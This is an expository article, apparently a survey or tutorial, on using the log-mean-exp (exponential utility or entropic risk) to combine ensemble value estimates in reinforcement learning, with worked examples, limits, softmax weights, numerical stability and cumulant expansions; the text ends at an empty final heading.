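# Exponential utility, entropic risk and generalised means for combining an ensemble of value functions in reinforcement learning

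## Value functions, ensembles and the need to combine them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many of its algorithms use value functions, which estimate how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. An agent with limited experience can have several conflicting estimates of the same value, and it must combine them into one number before it can compare its options. The log-mean-exp is a family of rules for combining them. The risk parameter β determines whether disagreement among the estimates raises the result, lowers it or has no effect. The formula predates this use. Economists derive it from exponential utility, a model of attitudes to risk, and financial mathematicians use it with the signs reversed, as the entropic risk measure.

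### Values and the Bellman equation

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward r for doing so. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Under a given policy, the value of a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on:

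V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

The Q-value of an action is the same expectation with the first action fixed as well:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

With γ = 0.9, a state from which the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has the value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

There is a shortcut to such sums, because the value now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. This is the Bellman equation. For the best possible policy, whose Q-values carry a star, it reads

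Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′)]

and the state that pays 1 forever satisfies it, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. An agent that had Q\* would only need to pick the action with the largest value. A learning agent has estimates, and it improves them by moving Q(s, a) towards the right-hand side of the equation, which it computes from its own current estimates. An error at s′ therefore spreads to the states that lead there, and the maximum tends to select actions whose values the agent has overestimated.

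### Why an agent keeps several estimates

A single value estimate for each action doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a row of seven states. The agent starts in the middle and has three moves. The left end gives a small, known reward, and the right end gives an unknown one. Three moves to the right would reveal the unknown reward, but an agent that mostly takes the action that looks best, and occasionally a random one, will seldom make all three. On a longer test chain of N states, any strategy that does not plan its exploration over several steps needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average, which is over half a million for N = 30.

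Their remedy is an ensemble of K estimates of the same value function, each produced by its own "head" on a shared neural network. At the start of each episode the agent picks one head at random and follows it throughout. If even one head assigns a high value to the unexplored end, the agent will eventually go there and find out whether the estimate is right.

The members have to differ for this to work. The simplest method is to start each one from different random weights. The bootstrap, a standard statistical technique, adds variety by giving each member its own dataset, drawn at random with replacement from the full one. On Atari games, Osband and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of resampling made little difference. They therefore trained all ten members on all the data, which left the random starting weights as the main source of variety.

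Resampling may also fail to make the members disagree where the agent has no data. If every reward so far has been zero, every resampled dataset contains only zero rewards, and all K members may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) therefore adds a fixed random network, called the prior function, to each trainable network. The member's prediction is the sum of the two, and training fits this sum to a noisy or resampled copy of the data. The trainable networks compensate for the prior functions where data are plentiful, so the members agree there, but their predictions differ where there are no data because their prior functions differ. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), which combines short-range planning with learned values for simulated robots,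 trains its K value networks in this way.

The scatter among the members roughly approximates a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of belief over possible value functions given the data. The prior-function paper proves that the match is exact when the function is linear in its parameters, the prior and the noise are Gaussian, and each member gets a fresh draw of both. Neural networks don't meet these conditions. With value functions, the training targets also depend on the estimates. As *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) points out, members that train on a shared target all estimate the value of one policy and express uncertainty about that policy only, while members with separate targets end up estimating the values of different policies. Ensembles can also agree where they have no data. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella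 and colleagues (2026) found that the disagreement of a ten-member ensemble collapsed between clusters of training points.

### Lack of knowledge and chance

Disagreement among the ensemble members is meant to reflect lack of knowledge rather than chance. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, explains the difference with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, and an observer starts out thinking every bias equally likely. After 6 heads in 10 flips, the observer's belief about the probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.14. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, it is 0.015. This uncertainty about the bias is epistemic, and more data shrink it towards zero. The randomness of the next flip is aleatoric uncertainty. With heads scored as 1 and tails as 0, its standard deviation stays at 0.49 however many flips the observer has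 seen.

A value is already an average over random outcomes. If a game pays 1 for heads and nothing for tails, and the coin lands heads 60% of the time, its value is 0.6, and ensemble members that have seen many flips should all give estimates close to that. Osband and colleagues contrast this with distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole distribution of returns. For a fair coin, the learned distribution approaches half its weight at 0 and half at 1, and further flips do not narrow it. Exploration needs epistemic uncertainty, since flipping a familiar coin again teaches the agent nothing. Epistemic uncertainty and randomness in returns are harder to separate in trained networks, and Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that ensembles often mix the two.

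### Simple ways to combine the estimates

Take an agent that must choose between two actions and holds five estimates of the value of each.

| Action | Estimates | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 9 | 11 |
| B | 4, 7, 9, 10, 15 | 9 | 13.2 | 3.63 | 4 | 15 |

The variances divide by K = 5, and not by K − 1, because the five estimates count here as the whole distribution.

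The mean favours A, by 10 to 9. A good statistical argument for averaging is that it can reduce error. Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2020), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles*, note that if the members' errors average zero, with variance σ² and correlation ρ between any two members, the average of K members has a mean squared error of (1 + ρ(K − 1))σ²/K. With five members, this is a fifth of a single member's mean squared error if the errors are uncorrelated, but no lower if all five make the same error. However, the mean does not reflect how much the members disagree, so B gets the same score as an action with five estimates of 9.

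The minimum also favours A, by 9 to 4. It is common in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test its estimates. Chenreddy and Delage describe it as a proxy for a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true value probably exceeds. The maximum favours B, by 15 to 11, which makes some sense for an agent that can try B and learn from the result. Both the minimum and the maximum depend on a single member, and both tend to become more extreme as the ensemble grows. According to *UNIQ* (2026), the expected minimum of K Gaussian estimates lies below the mean by a multiple of the standard deviation that grows roughly as √(2 log K). The multiple is 1.16 for five members and 1.54 for ten, so doubling the ensemble makes an agent that uses the minimum more cautious, even if nobody intended this.

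A compromise is to add a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. In *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017) choose the action with the largest mean + λ × standard deviation, where a positive λ sets the size of the bonus. The scores are 10 + 0.63λ for A and 9 + 3.63λ for B, so B is chosen once λ exceeds about one third. For offline learning, *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) subtracts the bonus as a penalty instead, and A is then chosen whatever the size of the penalty.

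### The log-mean-exp as a certainty equivalent

The log-mean-exp likewise covers optimism and pessimism with one parameter:

LME_β = (1/β) log[(1/K) Σ_k exp(βV_k)]

The formula multiplies each estimate by β, exponentiates the results and averages them, then takes the natural logarithm and divides by β. This would divide by zero at β = 0, so *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori et al., 2026) defines that case separately as the plain mean, which is also the limit as β approaches zero. A positive β gives more weight to larger estimates, and a negative β to smaller ones. As β increases from −∞ to ∞, the result rises from the lowest estimate through the mean to the highest. Near β = 0, it is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance.

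For action B at β = 0.5, the five exponentials are 7.4, 33.1, 90.0, 148.4 and 1,808.0. Their average is 417.4, whose logarithm is 6.03, and dividing by 0.5 gives a combined value of 12.07. The estimate of 15 accounts for 87% of the sum of the exponentials. The same calculation gives 10.10 for action A, so B ranks higher. At β = −0.5, the combined values are 6.61 for B and 9.90 for A, so A ranks higher.

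The theory of choice under risk gives these numbers a meaning. Treat B as a lottery that pays 4, 7, 9, 10 or 15, each with probability one fifth. A utility function u converts payoffs into satisfaction, and on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms a rational agent ranks lotteries by their average utility. Exponential utility is

u(x) = exp(βx)/β

where the division by β keeps the function increasing when β is negative. For β > 0 the curve bends upwards: a gain adds more utility than an equal loss removes, and the agent is risk-seeking. For β < 0 the curve flattens as x rises, and the agent is risk-averse.

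Average utilities are awkward to interpret (B's is about 835 at β = 0.5). The certainty equivalent converts them back into payoffs. It is the sure amount c that the agent values as highly as the lottery, so that u(c) = E[u(X)], or c = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]). Putting in exponential utility and the K estimates gives

exp(βc)/β = (1/K) Σ_k exp(βV_k)/β

exp(βc) = (1/K) Σ_k exp(βV_k)

c = (1/β) log[(1/K) Σ_k exp(βV_k)] = LME_β

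An agent with β = 0.5 is therefore indifferent between B and a guaranteed 12.07. The risk premium, the certainty equivalent minus the mean, is +3.07 for B and +0.10 for A. At β = −0.5, the premiums are −2.39 for B and −0.10 for A.

Ranking actions by certainty equivalent gives the same order as ranking them by average utility, because u is increasing. The certainty equivalent has the practical advantage of being in the same units as reward, so an algorithm can add it to rewards or use it in a Bellman equation. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to lack of knowledge. Their agent holds a belief ξ about which decision process μ it faces, and it scores a policy by

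(1/β) log ∫ exp(β E_μ[R]) dξ(μ)

where E_μ[R] is the policy's expected return if μ is the true process. Put K equally likely candidates in place of the belief, and this is the log-mean-exp of K values.

### Signs and symbols

Throughout, β > 0 means risk-seeking and β < 0 risk-averse, as in Eriksson and Dimitrakakis and in Jonnalagadda and colleagues. Notation varies across the literature. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* writes κ for β, and O'Donoghue uses a temperature τ = 1/β. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) uses α, with positive values meaning risk-averse. Finance measures risk, which should be larger when outcomes are worse, so the whole expression changes sign. *Set risk measures* (2024) gives the resulting formula for payoffs X, and *On E-Backtesting* (2026) gives it for losses L = −X with the parameter θ.

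| Symbol | Formula | Translation | Risk-averse when |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | (1/β) log E[exp(βX)] | as used here | β < 0 |
| κ | log Σ_k exp(κV_k) | κ = β, without the factors 1/κ and 1/K | never (κ > 0) |
| τ | τ log E[exp(X/τ)] | τ = 1/β | τ < 0 |
| α | −(1/α) log E[exp(−αX)] | α = −β | α > 0 |
| θ | (1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)] | θ = −β, and the result is −LME | always (θ > 0) |

Some papers are easy to misread even with the table to hand. *Risk-Averse Lander Site Selection under Altitude-Limited Information* (2026) uses β for what the table calls α, so a positive β there means caution. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which trains language-model agents to avoid rare disasters, uses the same sign of β as here but defines the risk premium as the mean minus the certainty equivalent, so the premium is positive for a cautious agent. O'Donoghue's text mistakenly places risk neutrality at τ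 → 0. Since τ = 1/β, neutrality is at τ → ∞.

The factors missing from the κ formula matter in some uses but not in others. Using a sum instead of the mean, while still dividing by β, raises the result by (log K)/β. For B at β = 0.5, this adds 3.22 and raises the result from 12.07 to 15.29, above the highest of the five estimates. The order of A and B does not change, because both have five members. Leaving out the division by κ as well changes how much the combined value counts relative to ordinary rewards in the same plan.

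Finally, β has units of 1/value, because only the product βV enters the exponential. A designer who multiplies all rewards by ten must therefore divide β by ten to keep the agent's choices the same.

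## From the lowest estimate through the average to the highest

The example actions A (estimates 9, 10, 10, 10, 11) and B (4, 7, 9, 10, 15) have the following log-mean-exp values as β increases.

| β | A | B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 9 | 4 | A |
| −5 | 9.32 | 4.32 | A |
| −2 | 9.63 | 4.80 | A |
| −1 | 9.80 | 5.55 | A |
| −0.5 | 9.90 | 6.61 | A |
| −0.1 | 9.98 | 8.37 | A |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | A |
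| 0.1 | 10.02 | 9.68 | A |
| 0.5 | 10.10 | 12.07 | B |
| 1 | 10.20 | 13.40 | B |
| 2 | 10.37 | 14.20 | B |
| 5 | 10.68 | 14.68 | B |
| ∞ | 11 | 15 | B |

B overtakes A at about β = 0.15, and this is the only change of order. Away from β = 0, the two actions tie when their sums of exponentials are equal, which after cancelling common terms means

exp(4β) + exp(7β) + exp(15β) = 2 exp(10β) + exp(11β)

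The only solutions to this equation are β = 0, where both sides equal 3 whatever the estimates are, and the crossing at β = 0.15. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of equation to prove that in a known, finite decision process the best policy changes at only finitely many values of β. Changing β between two consecutive values of this kind doesn't change what the agent does.

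### The limits at plus and minus infinity

Let M be the highest of the K estimates and take β > 0. Every exp(βV_k) is at most exp(βM), and at least one of them equals it. The average of the exponentials therefore lies between exp(βM)/K and exp(βM). Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

M − (log K)/β ≤ LME_β ≤ M

With K fixed, the gap (log K)/β shrinks to zero as β grows, so the limit is the maximum. Asadi and Littman (2016) prove the same limit for mellowmax in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*. Mellowmax has the same formula, but they use it to combine the values of different actions in one state, whereas an ensemble method combines several estimates for one action. Their proof also shows that if W members tie for the highest value, the gap is close to log(K/W)/β when β is large.

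For B at β = 1, the lower bound of 13.39 is almost equal to the actual value of 13.40 because the estimate of 15 is far above the others. For A, the bound is 9.39 and the actual value is 10.20. The gap is larger because the three estimates of 10 together contribute slightly more than the single 11. To guarantee a result within 0.1 of the maximum, β must be at least 16.1 with five members and 23.0 with ten.

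If one estimate is far above the rest, the result is close to the lower bound, M − (log K)/β, so adding members with ordinary estimates lowers it. At β = 1, going from 5 members to 50 reduces the result by log 10, or about 2.3, while the plain maximum stays the same.

The minimum follows by symmetry. Reversing the sign of β and of every estimate only reverses the sign of the result:

LME_−β(V_1, …, V_K) = −LME_β(−V_1, …, −V_K)

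With m as the lowest estimate and β < 0, the bound becomes

m ≤ LME_β ≤ m + (log K)/|β|

At β = −1 this places B between 4 and 5.61, and its value is 5.55.

If the candidates are not equally likely, each one's probability replaces 1/K, and the gap below the highest value becomes log(1/p)/β, where p is the probability of that value. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) applies the formula to an agent's belief about how its environment works. In the limits, the agent considers only the worst case, averages over its belief in the ordinary Bayesian way, or considers only the best case. At any finite positive β, the agent still discounts a high value for being improbable, but the discount grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

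### The mean, and the rise on either side of it

As β approaches zero, every exponential approaches 1, so the logarithm of their average approaches 0, and the formula becomes 0/0. L'Hôpital's rule replaces the numerator and the denominator by their derivatives with respect to β. The denominator's derivative is 1, and the numerator's is

Σ_k V_k exp(βV_k) / Σ_k exp(βV_k)

which at β = 0 is the plain mean.

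That the result never falls as β rises is a consequence of Jensen's inequality: for a convex function f, one that curves upwards, the average of f(x) is at least f of the average. Take 0 < a < b and let f(x) = x^(b/a), which is convex for positive x because b/a exceeds 1. Applying it to the numbers exp(aV_k) gives

[(1/K) Σ_k exp(aV_k)]^(b/a) ≤ (1/K) Σ_k exp(bV_k)

Taking the logarithm of both sides and dividing by b gives LME_a ≤ LME_b. The symmetry above extends this to negative values of β. Jensen's inequality, applied to the function exp(βx), connects the two ranges by showing that LME_β is at least the mean for β > 0 and at most the mean for β < 0. LME_β increases strictly with β unless all the estimates are equal.

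Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) state the same result in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* for a model's errors on its training data, which they combine with this formula instead of the usual average. Their theorem assumes a particular class of models, but the argument from Jensen's inequality holds for any list of numbers.

### How much each member counts

Suppose one estimate V_k changes slightly and the others stay put. Differentiating the log-mean-exp gives the effect on the result:

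∂LME_β/∂V_k = exp(βV_k) / Σ_j exp(βV_j) = w_k

The factor β from the exponential cancels the division by β, and the two factors of 1/K cancel each other. These w_k are the softmax weights, which are positive and add up to 1. For action B they are as follows.

| Estimate | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at β = −0.5 | 73.6% | 16.4% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Weight at β = 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
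| Weight at β = 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 86.6% |

The ratio of two members' weights is exp(β(V_j − V_k)), so a gap of 1/|β| between two estimates makes one count about 2.7 times as much as the other. At β = 0.5, that gap is 2 units of value. The same weights also describe a belief tilted towards the best or worst case. When β is positive, errors in the highest estimates affect the combined value most. If the member at 15 is slightly too high, about 87% of its error passes into the combined value, compared with 20% under the plain mean.

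The maximum is more extreme, since it gives every member except the highest a weight of zero. This can leave a learning algorithm with too little information. In *DecompRL*, Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) train language models to write programs and score each attempt 1 if it passes all tests and 0 if it doesn't. If they scored a batch of attempts by its maximum, an attempt would earn credit only when it was the sole success. They use the log-mean-exp instead, with a temperature (1/β) of 0.3 in one of their comparison runs with 16 attempts per problem. At that temperature, a batch with one success scores 0.30 and a batch with two scores 0.44, so a second success also raises the score.

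Because the weights add up to 1, adding a constant c to every estimate adds c to the result. If no estimate changes by more than ε, the result changes by at most ε. Asadi and Littman prove this second property, called non-expansion, directly from the formula. When the rule is used in a Bellman equation, non-expansion ensures that each update multiplies the difference between any two sets of values by at most the discount factor γ, so repeated updates converge to a single solution.

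### The softmax-weighted average is a different rule

It is tempting to use the weights to average the estimates:

S_β = Σ_k w_k V_k

This softmax-weighted average, or Boltzmann operator, also runs from the minimum through the mean to the maximum, but it gives different numbers in between. For action B:

| β | Log-mean-exp | Softmax-weighted average | Log-sum-exp divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5.55 | 4.19 | 3.94 |
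| −0.5 | 6.61 | 5.05 | 3.39 |
| −0.1 | 8.37 | 7.78 | −7.72 |
| 0.1 | 9.68 | 10.38 | 25.78 |
| 0.5 | 12.07 | 14.22 | 15.29 |
| 1 | 13.40 | 14.95 | 15.01 |

The exact relation comes from solving the definition of the weights for V_k:

V_k = LME_β + (1/β) log(K w_k)

Averaging both sides with the weights w_k, and then with equal weights u_k = 1/K, gives

S_β = LME_β + (1/β) KL(w‖u)

mean = LME_β − (1/β) KL(u‖w)

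where KL is the relative entropy, which is zero when the two sets of weights agree and positive otherwise. Li and colleagues derive both relations. For β > 0 the log-mean-exp therefore lies between the mean and the softmax-weighted average. For B at β = 0.5, it is 3.07 above the mean of 9 and 2.15 below the softmax-weighted average of 14.22.

Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Approximation*, show that the softmax-weighted average also lies within (log K)/β of the maximum. It is never further from the maximum than the log-mean-exp is. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) points out that the two rules can give the same result on any one set of values if each has its own suitable parameter. For B, the softmax-weighted average at β = 0.5 equals the log-mean-exp at about β = 2.06. The rules still respond differently when the estimates change.

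Raise B's estimate of 10 to 11, at β = 0.5. The log-mean-exp goes up from 12.07 to 12.16, but the softmax-weighted average goes down from 14.22 to 14.15. The derivative shows why:

∂S_β/∂V_k = w_k [1 + β(V_k − S_β)]

For β > 0 this is negative for every estimate more than 1/β below the average. Raising such an estimate also shifts weight to it from the higher ones, so the action's score can fall. This is odd for a rule meant to be optimistic.

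The consequences are worse inside a Bellman equation. Asadi and Littman construct a decision process with two states and two actions in which, at γ = 0.98 and β = 16.55, updates with the softmax-weighted average have two distinct solutions. The estimates of a standard learning algorithm moved between them and never converged. With mellowmax at the same parameter, the updates converged quickly to a single solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2019) keeps the softmax-weighted average but lets β grow without limit during the updates, which makes them converge to the optimal values. This method beat a standard deep Q-network on 40 of 49 Atari games. Because the average approaches the maximum as β grows, the method is little use to a designer who wants to keep a moderate attitude to disagreement.

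### What changes when a sum replaces the mean

In the last column of the table, using a sum instead of a mean adds (log K)/β, which puts the result above the highest estimate for β > 0 and below the lowest for β < 0. The distortion is worst when β is near zero, where the log-mean-exp is close to the mean but the log-sum-exp diverges.

The sum makes sense for choosing among actions, which is where reinforcement learning most often uses it. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) explains that the log-sum-exp of n action values is the most an agent can obtain if it receives a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus is 1/β times the entropy of its choice, a measure of randomness that runs from 0 to log n. Using an average instead of the sum corresponds to a penalty for departing from uniformly random choice, and *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (2019) notes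 that the two objectives differ only by a constant. The bonus has no such meaning for an ensemble, because the agent isn't choosing among its own estimates.

The offset leaves the order of A and B unchanged, but it doesn't cancel in a Bellman equation, where the agent adds the combined value to a reward at every step. Take the state that pays 1 forever, which at γ = 0.9 is worth 10, and suppose five members agree perfectly about it. With a log-sum-exp at β = 0.5, the offset is 3.22 and the equation becomes

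V = 1 + 0.9 × (V + 3.22)

whose solution is about 39. Nearly three quarters of that value comes from the offset, even though there is no disagreement to be optimistic about.

The problem is milder in planning. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* adds the combined value once, as a reward for the state in which a plan ends. If all plans have the same length, the offset is the same for all and doesn't change their order. If some finish the task early and receive no such reward, the offset favours the others. The formula lacks the factor 1/κ as well as 1/K, so at κ = 0.5 it also halves the log-mean-exp relative to the rewards collected along the way. *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (2019), which builds on that method, restores both factors. The stated reason is that the result then lies between the mean and the maximum of the ensemble and remains meaningful as a value.

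The offset also matters when K varies. Duplicating each of B's five estimates adds no information and leaves the log-mean-exp at β = 0.5 unchanged at 12.07, but it raises the log-sum-exp from 15.29 to 16.67. With the log-sum-exp, an action could therefore be chosen merely because it has more estimates.

### Computing it without overflow

Computing the formula directly can fail on ordinary values. According to *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019), exp(x) overflows when x exceeds about 11 in 16-bit half precision, 89 in single precision and 710 in double precision. Action B at β = 1 needs exp(15), which is too large for half precision. A negative β can cause underflow instead. If all estimates are near 1,000 and β = −1, double precision rounds every exponential to zero. The logarithm of zero is −∞, and after dividing by −1, the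 score that should be cautious becomes +∞.

The cure is to subtract the largest exponent first. Adapted to the log-mean-exp, the algorithm that Blanchard and colleagues recommend has four steps:

1. Compute x_k = βV_k for each member and let m be the largest x_k.
2. Add up exp(x_k − m) over all members except the one that attains m, and call the sum s.
3. The result is LME_β = [m + log(1 + s) − log K]/β.
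4. The weights, if needed, are w_k = exp(x_k − m)/(1 + s).

No exponential now exceeds 1, and any that rounds to zero is negligible. For B at β = 1, m is 15 and s is 0.0096, so the result is 15 + 0.0095 − 1.6094 = 13.40. Step 3 should use the library function log1p, which stays accurate when s is tiny. For negative β, the largest exponent belongs to the lowest estimate, so code that always subtracts the highest estimate can still overflow.

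Blanchard and colleagues compared the direct and shifted formulas in half precision on 2,500 sets of ten numbers from a network that classifies handwritten digits. The direct formula overflowed on 475 sets, and the shifted formula never did. The two had identical errors on 92% of the remaining sets, so shifting loses essentially no accuracy. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) also finds that the shifted computation of the softmax weights is stable.

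Shifting doesn't help when β is very close to zero. Step 3 then subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and dividing by a tiny β magnifies the rounding error. The plain mean, or the mean plus β/2 times the variance, is more reliable there.

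## The second-order expansion: mean plus a variance term

The mean plus β/2 times the variance gives the first two terms of an infinite series for the exact formula. The later terms depend on the shape of the estimates' distribution, and their size determines when the two-term formula is a good approximation.

### Deriving the series

Let μ be the mean of the estimates and D = V − μ the deviation of an estimate from it. Adding a constant to every estimate adds the same constant to the result, so LME_β is μ plus the log-mean-exp of the deviations. The series for the exponential function gives

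exp(βD) = 1 + βD + β²D²/2 + β³D³/6 + β⁴D⁴/24 + …

Now average over the members, writing m₂, m₃ and m₄ for the averages of D², D³ and D⁴. The term in βD disappears because the deviations average zero:

E[exp(βD)] = 1 + β²m₂/2 + β³m₃/6 + β⁴m₄/24 + …

Call everything after the 1 x, and use log(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + … Since x² begins with β⁴m₂²/4, the logarithm is

log E[exp(βD)] = β²m₂/2 + β³m₃/6 + β⁴(m₄ − 3m₂²)/24 + …

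Dividing by β and restoring the mean gives

LME_β = μ + (β/2)m₂ + (β²/6)m₃ + (β³/24)(m₄ − 3m₂²) + …

The coefficients μ, m₂, m₃ and m₄ − 3m₂² are the first four cumulants of the estimates, κ₁ to κ₄. The nth cumulant, κₙ, is the nth derivative at β = 0 of the cumulant generating function, log E[exp(βV)]. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third is the average cubed deviation, which measures lopsidedness. From the fourth onwards, cumulants differ from the average powers of the deviation. Statisticians use cumulants because each cumulant of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their cumulants of the same order.

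### Where the variance term comes from

Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt found the variance term in the 1960s, for any smooth utility function u. Suppose the certainty equivalent is μ + π, where π is the risk premium. Then u(μ + π) = E[u(μ + D)]. Expanding the left side to first order in π and the right side to second order in D leaves u′(μ)π ≈ u″(μ)σ²/2, or

π ≈ (u″(μ)/u′(μ)) × σ²/2

For exponential utility, u″/u′ equals β at every μ, so the variance term is (β/2)σ². Pratt's *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964, reprinted 2013) deals with this local measure of risk aversion and its relation to the premium for an arbitrary risk. *A new approximation for the risk premium with large risks* (2021) points out that the Arrow–Pratt formula is valid only for small risks.

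Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, applied constant risk sensitivity to control and gave methods for finding the policy whose reward has the highest certainty equivalent, but these methods require a known decision process. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, saw no obvious way to turn exponential utility into an algorithm that learns without a model of the environment. Instead, they applied the risk attitude to temporal differences, the gaps between a current estimate and its updated target. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis cite them, among others, for the expansion of the return as mean plus (β/2) × variance. Their own criterion uses the variance of the expected return across candidate environments, which excludes the randomness within a single run.

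### Gaussian estimates and skewed ones

For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the series stops after the variance term. The average of exp(βx) is an integral whose exponent is βx − (x − μ)²/(2σ²), and completing the square turns this into

βμ + β²σ²/2 − (x − μ − βσ²)²/(2σ²)

The last part is the exponent of another Gaussian, with its centre moved by βσ², and it integrates to 1 once normalised. What remains is E[exp(βV)] = exp(βμ + β²σ²/2), so

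LME_β = μ + (β/2)σ²

exactly, for every β. O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, writes this as μ + σ²/(2τ) and adds a bonus of the same form to the agent's estimated rewards. Constants aside, the Gaussian is the only distribution whose series ends. A finite ensemble is never exactly Gaussian, even if its members are draws from one, because its log-mean-exp cannot exceed its highest estimate. With five draws, that is on average 1.16σ above the mean, and the Gaussian formula goes beyond it once βσ exceeds 2.3.

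The third cumulant distinguishes ensembles that have the same mean and variance. The ensembles (8, 8, 8, 8, 13) and (5, 10, 10, 10, 10) both have mean 9 and variance 4, but the third cumulant is +12 for the first and −12 for the second. At β = −0.5, the mean plus the variance term is 8 for both, while the log-mean-exp is 8.41 for the first and 7.65 for the second. A cautious agent has good reason to care about this difference, since the outlier in the second ensemble predicts a bad outcome, while the one in the first is optimistic.

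At β = 0.5 the values are 10.35 and 9.59, so an optimistic agent ranks them in the same order. The coefficient β²/6 is positive whatever the sign of β, so risk-averse and risk-seeking agents both favour a long upper tail over a long lower one, even though they disagree about variance. Jonnalagadda and colleagues argue that mean-variance methods describe the limit of very weak risk aversion, and that at moderate levels the omitted terms are needed to produce distinctly cautious behaviour.

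### How small β has to be

For the running example, the deviations of B are −5, −2, 0, 1 and 6, so its second, third and fourth cumulants are 13.2, 16.8 and −135.12. Those of A are 0.4, 0 and −0.08. The two series are

A: 10 + 0.2β − 0.003β³ + …

B: 9 + 6.6β + 2.8β² − 5.63β³ + …

If the expansion stops at the variance term, they are equal at β = 1/6.4, or about 0.156. The exact crossing is at 0.150, so the short formula gives the wrong order only between these two values. Including the third cumulant moves the estimate to 0.147, and including the fourth as well moves it to 0.149.

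Further from zero the approximation to B deteriorates.

| β | βσ | Mean + variance term | With third cumulant | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.63 | 2.40 | 5.20 | 5.55 |
| −0.5 | −1.82 | 5.70 | 6.40 | 6.61 |
| −0.1 | −0.36 | 8.34 | 8.37 | 8.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 9.66 | 9.69 | 9.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 12.30 | 13.00 | 12.07 |
| 1 | 3.63 | 15.60 | 18.40 | 13.40 |

At β = 1 the short formula puts B above its highest estimate of 15, and at β = −1 it puts B below its lowest estimate of 4. Adding more terms doesn't reliably help here. At β = 1 the exact value is 13.4, but stopping after the second, third, fourth and fifth cumulants gives 15.6, 18.4, 12.8 and 2.0.

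The product βσ, which has no units, is what has to be small. Dividing the risk premium by σ gives

(LME_β − μ)/σ = βσ/2 + (βσ)²κ₃/(6σ³) + (βσ)³κ₄/(24σ⁴) + …

where κ₃/σ³ and κ₄/σ⁴ depend only on the shape of the distribution. For an ensemble split evenly between μ − σ and μ + σ, the exact premium is log(cosh(βσ))/β, and its series converges only when |βσ| is below π/2, or about 1.57. The same β of 1 that fails for B works well for A, whose σ is 0.63: the formula gives 10.20, and the exact value rounds to the same figure. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a history of risk-averse control, instead asks for the parameter times the variance to be small. That product has the units of value, so whether it counts as small depends on the scale of the rewards.

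Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove an error bound for any bounded distribution. If R is the distance between the highest and lowest possible values, the terms after the variance sum to at most β²R³/48 in absolute value, which is no more than half the variance term when |β| ≤ 12σ²/R³. For B, where R = 11, this condition holds up to |β| = 0.119, although the error doesn't reach half the variance term until |β| exceeds 1. A companion bound limits the size of the whole risk premium to |β|R²/8. It is also conservative, particularly over long horizons. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values can range from 0 to 100, so the bound guarantees a premium below 1 only if |β| is under 0.0008.

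### When the exact value is infinite

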